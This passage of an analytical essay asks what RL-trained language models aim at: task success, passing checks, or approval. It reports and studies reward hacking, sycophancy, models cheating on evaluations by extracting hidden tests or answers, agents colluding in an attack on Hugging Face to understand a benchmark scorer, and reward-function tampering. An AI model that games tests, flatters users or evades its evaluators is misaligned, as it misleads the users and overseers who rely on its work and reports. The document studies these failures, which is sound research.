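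Researchers have tried to assign credit to individual decisions more precisely. GiGPO, as described in the related-work review of *AgentOPSD* (2026), finds situations that recur across attempts, such as the same file open and the same test failing. It compares what the model did next in each case and combines this with a comparison of complete episodes. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the balance between the two comparisons at each decision, according to how improbable the model's response was. In tests with small models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it reports the highest average success rates among the methods it compared in two simulated environments, one for household tasks and one for online shopping.

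Another approach grades individual steps against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *TRCA* (2026) uses rubrics to assign credit to each step, alongside the total reward from the environment. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, cites similar work on software agents. A rubric can reward reading a file as soon as the model does it, which speeds up learning if the rubric is right. But the grade for each step then depends on a judge, as it does when a judge compares first replies, and the step's actual effects influence training only through the final reward.

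Zhang also points out that a step's plausibility, or how well it predicts success, may differ from its causal contribution. Researchers can measure that contribution by restoring the environment to its exact state before the step, running the rest of the episode with the original action and with an alternative, and comparing the average rewards. This is feasible for a folder of files on an isolated computer, but much harder for a live website or a conversation with a person.

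### The source of the reward and its reach

Zhang and colleagues give a formal version of the contrast between training on single responses and training agents. In the one-step problem, the only state is the prompt, the action is a complete response, and the episode then ends. Training maximises the average reward for a response, E[r(a)]. In the many-step problem, the environment has a state s_t at each time t, and the model receives an observation o_t that may reveal only part of it. After an action a_t the environment moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Training maximises the average of the discounted total

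Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)

A coding agent never sees the whole state of the computer, but it can learn that opening a file or running a program reveals something it needs. In the one-step problem, there is nothing more to find out after the response.

They call the one-step form "preference-based reinforcement fine-tuning", but they allow its reward to come from either a learned reward model or a rule-based verifier. This groups R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with answer keys, with InstructGPT and separates both from agents. The contrast combines the source of the reward (a judge or an automatic check) with what the reward scores (a single response or the result of many turns), though the two can vary separately.

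Lang and colleagues show that judges can also provide rewards that cover many turns. Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), learns from comparisons of two complete conversations. In one experiment, they trained a model to teach a topic to a simulated student, with preferences based on a written description of effective learning. Their multi-turn methods did significantly better than training that treated each turn separately. In another experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to get the highest possible price. Learning from comparisons of conversations worked about as well as learning from explicit rewards, even though a comparison contains less information than a price. These results show that preference judgments can be used to train a model over many turns, but they provide little evidence of how common or effective this is in practice, because the people in both experiments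 were simulated and the trained model was T5, a much older design than today's chatbots.

| Source of reward | One response | Many turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | InstructGPT: a reward model trained on people's rankings scores each reply | MTPO: training uses preferences between complete conversations |
| Automatic check | R1-Zero: a program compares the answer with a stored one | GiGPO: the environment gives a reward for completing the task |

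Some methods belong in more than one cell of the table. *TRCA* combines a reward from the environment with rubric scores for each step. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn conversation, describes versions of DPO that learn from preferences between whole sequences of turns. If other models produced those sequences, the trained model learns from the results of the other models' actions, so the method is closer to imitation than its place in the table suggests.

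Butlin's argument supports the right-hand column of the table in every row. Lang and colleagues classify ordinary preference fine-tuning as a contextual bandit problem, in which each prompt is a new situation and the response doesn't affect the next prompt. R1-Zero's training has the same form if a complete response counts as one action. But the teacher in the MTPO experiment can learn to ask a question because the student's reply will improve the next explanation. A judge provides the reward, but the teacher's learning still depends on what its actions lead to.

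Outcome-based training is more common than preference fine-tuning when a model learns from long sequences of its own actions, because the results are easier to judge. A program can run tests after thousands of long episodes, but a person would have to read something the length of a novel to judge one episode of 131,000 tokens. This advantage would shrink if language models became reliable judges of long episodes.

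### Whether a single response has many steps

The division between the columns is less sharp than it looks in the table, because each token of a response becomes part of the input for the next. Butlin says that a system can't produce words for the sake of later words unless, during training, its outputs affected its later inputs and it had some way to evaluate whole sequences. Pretraining doesn't meet these conditions, but reinforcement learning on a model's own responses does, because each token affects the later inputs and the score covers the whole sequence. Training can then favour a sentence early in a reply because it sets up a better ending, just as it favoured reading the file.

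Lang and colleagues note that their many-step framework also covers this case, with each token as an action. The environment is then trivial, since the next state is just the old text with one more token. It adds no new information, and actions never fail in it as a command on a computer can. A model might learn from such an environment to organise its writing or to write down an intermediate result it will need later, but it can't learn to find out something new about the world or to recover when an action has unexpected effects.

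Whether this counts as interaction with an environment depends on whether we treat the model's own text as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on such choices. In their account, agency requires a boundary around the system, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and adaptation in light of that goal, and each requirement can only be judged relative to a chosen reference frame.

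A stick may count as part of the person using it or part of the environment. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone never rules out such descriptions, since any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. A policy that always responds the same way to the same input counts as adaptive if adaptation only requires different outputs for different inputs, but not if it requires the policy itself to change.

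They conclude that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Their examples support only the weaker claim that some choice is necessary, and training history gives reasons for making one choice rather than another. An update changes the model's weights but not the environment, so the boundary between them doesn't depend on an observer. Training also used a definite reward, so it can't be described as having zero reward everywhere. Training history doesn't determine whether the model's own text belongs to the model or the environment, because the weights produce the text and the text also comes back as input. It seems best to treat instrumental learning as a matter of degree. Reinforcement learning on single responses provides some, and training with tools provides much more, since the model has to deal with observations it didn't write.

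### Habits, plans and reasons

Even a model that is clearly an agent in Butlin's sense might have no internal state that represents its goal. He attributes goals to whole systems and functions to their parts. DQN qualifies as an agent because of how it learned. It learned to estimate how much reward each action would bring, and it could use these descriptive estimates without representing the treasure as something to obtain.

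Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* explains the distinction in psychology between habitual and goal-directed control. In habitual control, a system learns the values of actions and chooses based on them. In goal-directed control, it represents separately how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and combines the two to choose. Suppose a system has learned to open a door to get the treasure behind it, and is then informed that the treasure has become worthless. A goal-directed system can stop opening the door immediately, while a purely habitual one will continue until further experience lowers the value it assigns to that action.

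In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) uses a similar distinction to separate two forms of agency. Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of the environment to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Such a system represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them.

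Dung objects that this describes only goal-directed control. Many philosophers require more for acting on a reason, because otherwise the brain's unconscious calculations for moving an arm might count. He proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them would be enough. That may better capture what people ordinarily mean by a reason, but a goal representation requires less. A state that specifies a result and guides the search for a way to reach it can be satisfied or unsatisfied even if the system never reflects on it.

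Dung compares agents on five dimensions: acting for reasons, goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and efficacy. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else carrying out the action. These dimensions help to distinguish what training contributes from what deployment contributes. A text-only model has no efficacy on his account, but it gains some as soon as a developer connects it to a command line, with no change in its weights. Training on long episodes can add a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which Dung treats as the minimal form of planning.

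Pretraining may supply part of the ability to look ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the possible outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency, and gives less weight to the history of learning than Butlin does. Butlin observes that language models are well suited to predicting the consequences of actions. He imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each of several replies. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and use both abilities to choose a reply, it could act instrumentally. Reinforcement learning could supply the evaluation, or train the network to use predictions it could already make.

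A model can have such information without acting on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied models moving around simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the models' beliefs from their reports and internal activity, and inferred the values of actions from their behaviour. The models often held information about the situation and the value of actions more reliably than they acted on it. Their choices became more definite around a certain point in the reasoning, but changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the preferred action.

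Training on results could strengthen the connection between what a model represents and what it does, since a model that represents a wall correctly but still walks into it doesn't reach the exit. But Okcu and colleagues don't claim to know why the models failed, and a lack of outcome-based training is only one possible cause.

The goal in a particular episode usually comes from outside the model. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025; working paper, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the goals of present AI agents, while the systems choose sub-goals and carry out plans. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car chooses the route. Similarly, when a user asks for a bug fix, a trained model decides to read the file. Training explains why the model treats reading the file as a step towards a fix, but the fix is its goal in this episode because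 the user asked for it.

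## What the trained system aims at: success, the check or approval

A user who asks for a bug fix wants a program that works, but training rewarded the model when its programs passed tests. Working programs usually pass and broken ones usually fail, so a state that made the model write working programs would also have made it pass tests. The training history therefore seems to fit both the goal of writing working programs and the goal of passing tests. Preference fine-tuning creates the same ambiguity, since people who know the subject usually approve of true answers. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using a frog as the example.

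### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and it stays fed because many such things are flies. In 1990 Jerry Fodor used this case against theories that derive what a state represents from what evolution selected. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he assumed, unrealistically, that all flies and only flies are small, dark and moving where the frog lives. Snapping at flies would then have been just as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so evolutionary history couldn't determine which of the two the frog's detector is for. This matters because what the state represents determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet has made an error if its state represents flies, but not if the state represents small, dark, moving things.

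A related problem remains even if one of the two conditions sometimes holds without the other. Karen Neander describes antelopes that evolve a new form of haemoglobin. It takes up more oxygen, so the antelopes can climb higher, find richer summer pasture, stay healthier and leave more offspring. Each of these effects helps explain why the new haemoglobin spread, so each is a candidate for its function.

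Training produces chains of the same kind. A state leads the model to check the case n = 0, so the program returns the right value and the tests pass. The software then records a reward of 1, and the update strengthens the state. In preference fine-tuning, a state leads the model to recall that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so its answer is true. A rater who knows the capital prefers that answer, and the reward model learns to score such answers highly.

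Neander looks at what the frog's visual system responds to. The system isn't sensitive to whether an object is nutritious or is a fly, so evolution can't have selected it for that sensitivity, and she concludes that its state represents a small, dark, moving thing. On Millikan's theory, the state represents frog food. Nicholas Agar combines the two into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, which gives "fly". Others accept that there is no single answer. Bergman (2021) compares the frog's case to ordinary vagueness and gives reasons to think that human beliefs don't share the problem.

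These proposals would give different results for a coding model. Neander's approach suggests asking what the network can distinguish, since a model that registers no difference between a correct program and one that merely passes the tests can't be aiming at one rather than the other. On Millikan's approach, a state would be aimed at what it had to bring about for training to keep it, which was a pass. Papineau's idea of a specific function favours the state's most immediate effect, which came before the pass and was a correct program if the state passed tests by getting programs right.

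Unlike the flies and dots in Fodor's imagined case, success, passing the check and approval do not always occur together in training. When they don't, how the update changes the model is evidence about what training selects for.

| Source of reward | Conditions that usually coincide | What training does when they separate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The answer is true, and the judge approves | Reinforces a falsehood that the judge approves of |
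| Automatic check | The task is done, and the check passes | Reinforces a wrong program that passes |
| Either | The judge approves or the check passes, and the reward is high | Reinforces whatever has the high reward, but in normal training these never separate |

In the first two rows, the update always follows approval or the check, never truth or success alone. The third row is closer to Fodor's frog, because the software computes the reward from the verdict. Unless something breaks, we can't tell from any episode whether training selected a state for passing the check or for raising the reward.

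### One hack in every seven

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the same problem. Thirty are correct and pass the tests, five pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests (reward hacks), and 65 fail. The verifier gives all 35 passing programs a reward of 1, so one in seven reinforced programs is a hack. GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of √(0.65/0.35) ≈ +1.36 and each failing one −0.73, so it reinforces a hack as much as a correct program.

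In the simplified case where every response has its own adjustable number, the probabilities of all passing responses grow by the same proportion. Right programs therefore stay six times as common as hacks while the failures disappear. If training continued until every attempt passed, about 86 of every 100 programs would be right and 14 would be hacks. The share of hacks would have nearly tripled, even though a hack never earned more reward than a right program. On a harder problem, where only one program in 100 is right and five exploit the tests, five of every six reinforced attempts are hacks. If the task is impossible as set, every reinforced attempt is a hack.

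Whether a hack is a malfunction depends on the state that produced it. One state might make the model work through unusual inputs, and it may have helped only by making programs correct. If that state contributes to a hack, it has malfunctioned. Another state might make the model look for a file containing the expected outputs. Like the states that led a model to delete failing tests, it is working properly when it produces a hack. A state can have this function even if it succeeds only five times in 100, as the eyeblink reflex shows.

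The difficult case is a single state that contributed to all 35 passes by specifying a result and leaving other parts of the network to determine how to reach it. The historical account favors passing the tests as the state's function, because passing the tests explains all 35 reinforcements, while getting the program right explains only 30. The larger the share of successes that are hacks, the stronger this argument becomes. Someone could still argue that the state's function is to produce correct programs and that the five hacks were accidents, since the state would have received six-sevenths of the same reinforcement without them. But hacks aren't randomly distributed, as accidents would be. They happen when the model does particular things, which training makes more likely.

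On this reading, the model performs its function when it hacks the tests, even though the user would reasonably call that a failure. The hack is also unexpectedly good evidence of a directive representation. A model that writes a genuine solution when it can and exploits the tests when it can't is using very different behaviours to reach the same result, a pass, which meets Ward's condition of state-behaviour decouplability.

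### Approval and truth

The equivalent failure in preference fine-tuning is sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied position even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. Examples include confirming a mistaken calculation and accepting a false premise. Sycophancy often increases after preference fine-tuning, according to the paper, because a reward model can learn from people's comparisons to score agreement highly.

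The classic evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues in 2023. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark paper on sycophancy, they analysed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised the chance that a response was chosen by about 6 per cent. Optimising against a preference model amplified this tendency, and sycophantic replies won in nearly half of the cases involving difficult misconceptions.

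Training can amplify such a small bias. Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 56 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of log(56/44) ≈ 0.24. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2.4), or about 11, so a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 92 per cent of the time. More generally, training makes agreement more common only if the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average exp(r/β) than its other replies. If raters preferred corrections, the same training would make the model disagree more. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a result of this kind by Shapira and Benade, who showed that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data.

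A well-known failure in 2025 involved a different kind of approval, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explains that adding a reward based on these ratings weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

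The person who gives the thumbs-up is often the one whose plan the reply has just praised, so this approval probably depends more on agreement than a stranger's would. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes supporting experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again, although talking to agreeable models had made their attitudes more extreme. OpenAI's account is a retrospective explanation, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that changing whose approval counts changes what training selects for.

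Sycophancy is common in newer measurements, though the rates depend on what researchers count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* collects several measurements from 2025. In one, a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average (range 46.6 to 95.1 per cent). In another, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of medical and mathematical cases, but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent.

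Agreement can also be the right response, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) distinguishes appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement, where the model should correct or qualify what the user said. It finds that human preference data favour validating responses mainly when agreement is appropriate, which weakens the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The profile changed only the input, so the models' behaviour depends on more than what the preference data rewarded.

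Sycophancy can arise even without anyone approving of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with DPO and similar methods on pairs of responses that seemed unrelated to agreement. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the winning responses was relative to the model that wrote the losing ones, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to become. The signal was spread throughout the dataset, and the trained model acquired the habit along with everything else that distinguished one writer from the other. In such a case, winning approval by agreeing can't explain why the relevant states persisted, because the judgements were never about agreement.

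A sycophantic answer is poor evidence that a model aims at approval. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends giving the model the same question from users with opposite opinions, and measuring agreement separately from correctness. This can show that a model follows the user instead of the facts, but the model might do so only because a stated opinion triggers it to repeat that opinion. If approval were the goal, the model would have to adapt how it seeks approval to each user, for example by flattering one who likes flattery and bluntly contradicting one who enjoys an argument.

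### Cheating on tests

Coding agents provide clearer evidence, because the difference between doing a task and passing a check is often easy to see. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a higher detected rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using disallowed strategies, to score better without solving the task as intended. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

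METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Still, the estimate is more than 20 times higher when the evaluator counts checks passed instead of tasks done, which shows how much the two standards of success can differ in a capable model.

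OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI's own documentation is consistent with the finding. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks". Earlier models also behaved this way. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on four scenarios and found that o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, hacked by far the most, often even when instructed not to.

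If o3's goal had been to do what the user asked, those instructions should have worked. Their failure suggests that something else was guiding the model, but it might have been a strong habit rather than a goal. The same comparison found that small differences in the prompt changed behaviour, and METR also believes that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat. A state that specified "make the check pass" should guide behaviour more consistently than that, unless the wording determines whether the state becomes active.

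In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

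A mistake in the benchmark gave many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them and reject any obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to make a pass seem legitimate. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so submitting the answers would have been enough to pass.

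This is hard to explain as a fixed habit of submitting whatever the check accepts, because the agents had a wrong picture of the scorer and so didn't use a method that would have passed. Their behaviour depended on this mistaken description but kept heading for the same result, as one would expect if a directive state were working together with a descriptive one. That result was a favourable verdict from the scorer, as the agents understood it, rather than completion of the task.

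However, some agents took part in experiments that risked failure on their own tasks in order to get information for the others. An agent aiming only at its own score would have had less reason to do this. The agents may have taken on a shared project, or been following instructions from other agents. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also didn't investigate the models' training, so their findings can't show which past successes, if any, gave the agents' states the function of winning over a scorer.

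### Whether reward itself is the target

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily value its reward signal. When someone eats pizza with friends, the pleasure reinforces the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts are about pizza and friends, so the person learns to seek pizza and friends. Similarly, if an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen whatever made the robot recognise rubbish and pick it up, which doesn't require the robot to think about the button.

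Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, this doesn't imply that they will want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the object and for reaching red things. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it didn't produce animals that care primarily about that. Theorems that guarantee the highest possible reward don't show that agents will want reward either, because they assume that the agent explores far more than a real one would. An agent that never tries a rewarding action isn't trained to seek it, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it.

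This is Fodor's problem in another form, and it applies equally to every candidate goal. If selection can't single out reward, it can't single out putting rubbish in the bin either. Someone would have to put a second red object in the room to find out which goal the agent had acquired. The failure this might reveal is usually called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a reward hack, which earns reward during training. *Reward Function Design* connects it with systems that evaluate their plans using a learned estimate of reward, which is close to the real reward in training but can differ from it in unfamiliar situations.

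Turner's account favours rubbish over the button as the robot's goal because training can only strengthen computations that already occur, and a new robot has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. This is a real answer to the indeterminacy, because a state must exist and contribute to success before training can give it a function. It was also the weakest part of the essay when applied to language models, and Turner withdraws the argument in a later reply because pretraining has already taught these models what rewards and graders are. Thoughts about reward or tests can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen them if they help.

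He still thinks the main conclusion holds, because most of what people call reward hacking is what he calls specification gaming, where a model satisfies the specification in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into its program. A reward optimiser would try to increase the reward itself, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led a model towards opportunities to do this. The model altered its reward function in only eight of 33,000 trials.

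Those trials are evidence against one way of pursuing reward, and Turner acknowledges that other ways remain untested. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. If a model writes "To get higher reward, I should do X", it could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, pursuing reward as a means to some other goal, or pursuing reward as its ultimate goal.

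Turner's test offers the agent a choice between reward without a completed task and a completed task without reward. This separates models that aim at success from all others, but a model that cares only about passing tests would make the same choice as one that cares about the reward number. The formal version of his prediction distinguishes these two by also requiring that the system try to influence the reward signal itself. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably chooses the reward, although he considers such a model more likely than he did in 2022. If he is right, most hacking models aim at nothing beyond passing the check.

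### Reward as evidence

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes a different proposal, in which reward is important but is not the target. The paper is about people and other animals, in whom reward seems to have two roles. It has to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, like those from food or injury, and it should also be what the creature ultimately tries to achieve. Innate signals suit the first role, but if they also filled the second, science and love would only be means to more of them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that set them off.

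On De Font-Reaulx's account, a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to obtain. In sight, a signal from the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the signal. Similarly, when a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, the cheese raises its estimate of the sound's value. A reward signal produced by pressing a button would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knew its source could disregard it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward signal is also the target.

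If this applies to a language model, a hack could be a mistake by the model's own standard. Suppose the model's underlying target was a working program and a passed test was its evidence of one. The five hacks would then have supplied false evidence. According to De Font-Reaulx, learning can still reach the right values from a noisy signal, provided the signal is correct on average. Learning goes wrong if, for example, the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Tests with an exploitable weakness are like the sugar signal, because they give every program that uses the weakness a reward of 1 when its real value is 0. The model would then learn to hack even though hacking doesn't satisfy its target.

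This account depends on showing that the target was a working program. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and adds that nothing in the world need correspond to it. Someone could organise his whole life around holiness even if holiness didn't exist. The definition leaves open whether the quantity in a coding model varies with working programs or with passed tests. If it varies with passed tests, the evidence was never misleading and the description is simpler. The account also requires a representation of value, which policy-gradient training doesn't guarantee. GRPO, for example, calculates the expected score outside the network, from the group's average score.

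*Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay with a similar view of reward, distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions are meant to bring about, from success metrics, which measure how valuable those states are. An agent acquires target states by optimising a success metric. On this account, Turner is right that agents usually don't pursue reward as such, but learning still optimises reward. The essay's strongest argument for this concerns agents that never stop learning, which have to weigh what they already value against the chance of discovering something better. Once a model's weights are fixed, that kind of learning has ended, and only the pursuit of the target states continues.

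So reward can be the success metric in training without being what the finished model pursues, but the model's target state could still be either a working program or a passed check. Misleading evidence could help distinguish the two. Suppose a user mentions that one of the tests is wrong and will reject any correct program. A model that treats tests as evidence of a working program should fix the program and let that test fail, while a model that aims at the check will change the program until the faulty test passes.

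## What each kind of training changes inside the network

How a model responds to a faulty test is evidence of what result it aims for, but it doesn't show what inside the network produced the response. Fine-tuning may have built a new state that specifies that result, or it may only have given more influence to a state that pretraining had already formed. The second possibility is plausible because tracking what people want already helps a network predict text about them.

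### Success over many attempts

If fine-tuning builds something new, a model should afterwards solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is

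1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Suppose there are two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
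| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model gives a much better answer than the base model to someone who asks once, but the base model is better for someone who can ask 128 times and check every answer.

Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Outcome-based training seemed to make some of the base model's occasional solutions common and others even rarer.

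A model with hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one attempt with sound reasoning on 24 of the 25 it solved, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

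*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, provides evidence for the same conclusion. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, when it always chose the most probable next token. With sampling instead, the model from before reinforcement learning solved the problems in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, and it solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

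In other experiments, models learned to solve problems that they apparently couldn't solve before training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a family of artificial puzzles, 742 for training and 100 for testing, on which a model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. If the puzzles were equally hard, the 12,800 failures on the test puzzles would put the original success rate below about one in 4,000. The paper also describes ProRL, a project in which prolonged training enabled a model to solve more puzzles of the kinds that its base model did badly on. These results show that outcome-based training can go beyond what the base model does in practice, but the puzzles were chosen or built to be unfamiliar, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary mathematics.

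Training may add something new inside the network even where the base model sometimes succeeds. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts might do so through a lucky sequence of tokens, while solving it nine times in ten might require an internal state that keeps the solution on track. Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can't distinguish a model that acquired such a state from one that only became less likely to make mistakes along the way.

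Yue and colleagues also note that their models worked alone on single problems, and suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns might produce abilities that this training didn't. Instrumental learning has the most opportunity to occur in that multi-turn setting, so their results don't count against the most likely source of new goal representations.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten published models before and after training and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent had stayed the same. Both kinds of training had this effect. DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged in the smaller of two Tülu 3 models and 95.2 per cent in the larger. DeepSeek's long run of outcome-based training left 86 per cent unchanged in R1-Zero. Ordinary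 imitation training left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

Further experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that how many weights change depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. About 90 per cent of the weights stayed the same when developers trained a model to imitate its own successful answers, compared with only about 7 per cent when they ran DPO on text unlike the model's own. These results don't support a simple division in which imitation teaches a model new things while reinforcement learning and DPO only adjust what it knows.

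Many of the weights counted as unchanged also received updates too small to be stored. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before the stored value changes. Reinforcement learning uses small steps because large ones make it unstable, and most of these steps fall below that threshold.

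In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a method designed for this format and found that outcome-based training left between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, a lower range than in the earlier study. Most of the apparent stability vanished when they made the training steps larger. However, rounding didn't explain everything, because the visible changes kept occurring in the same parts of the network. Five runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. The overlap disappeared when Zhu and colleagues rearranged the starting network's weights without changing its outputs. So pretraining largely determines where later changes occur.

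The two kinds of training also seem to change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues started from one model and compared DPO with PRIME, an outcome-based method that also estimates a reward for each step. DPO changed 13 per cent of the weights and PRIME changed 23 per cent. PRIME changed 59 per cent of the weights that DPO changed, compared with the 23 per cent expected if the two sets were unrelated. The two runs also used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward source, but it gives no sign that outcome-based training changes a separate part of the network.

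The overlap also does not show that the two methods teach the same thing, because training runs can change the same parts of a network in unrelated ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the changes that two outcome-based runs made to each layer and found them nearly orthogonal, so knowing the direction of one set of changes would barely help predict the direction of the other.

### What DPO did to toxic text

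To find out what a change in the weights does, researchers have to identify what the affected parts of the network do. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for DPO in GPT-2 medium, a small model that was already old. Each layer of such a network contains thousands of units. A unit compares the network's current activity with a stored pattern and adds a fixed vector to that activity, more strongly the closer the match. The vector makes some words more likely. Lee and colleagues found units whose vectors made insults and obscenities more likely, and subtracting one of these vectors made the model's text less toxic.

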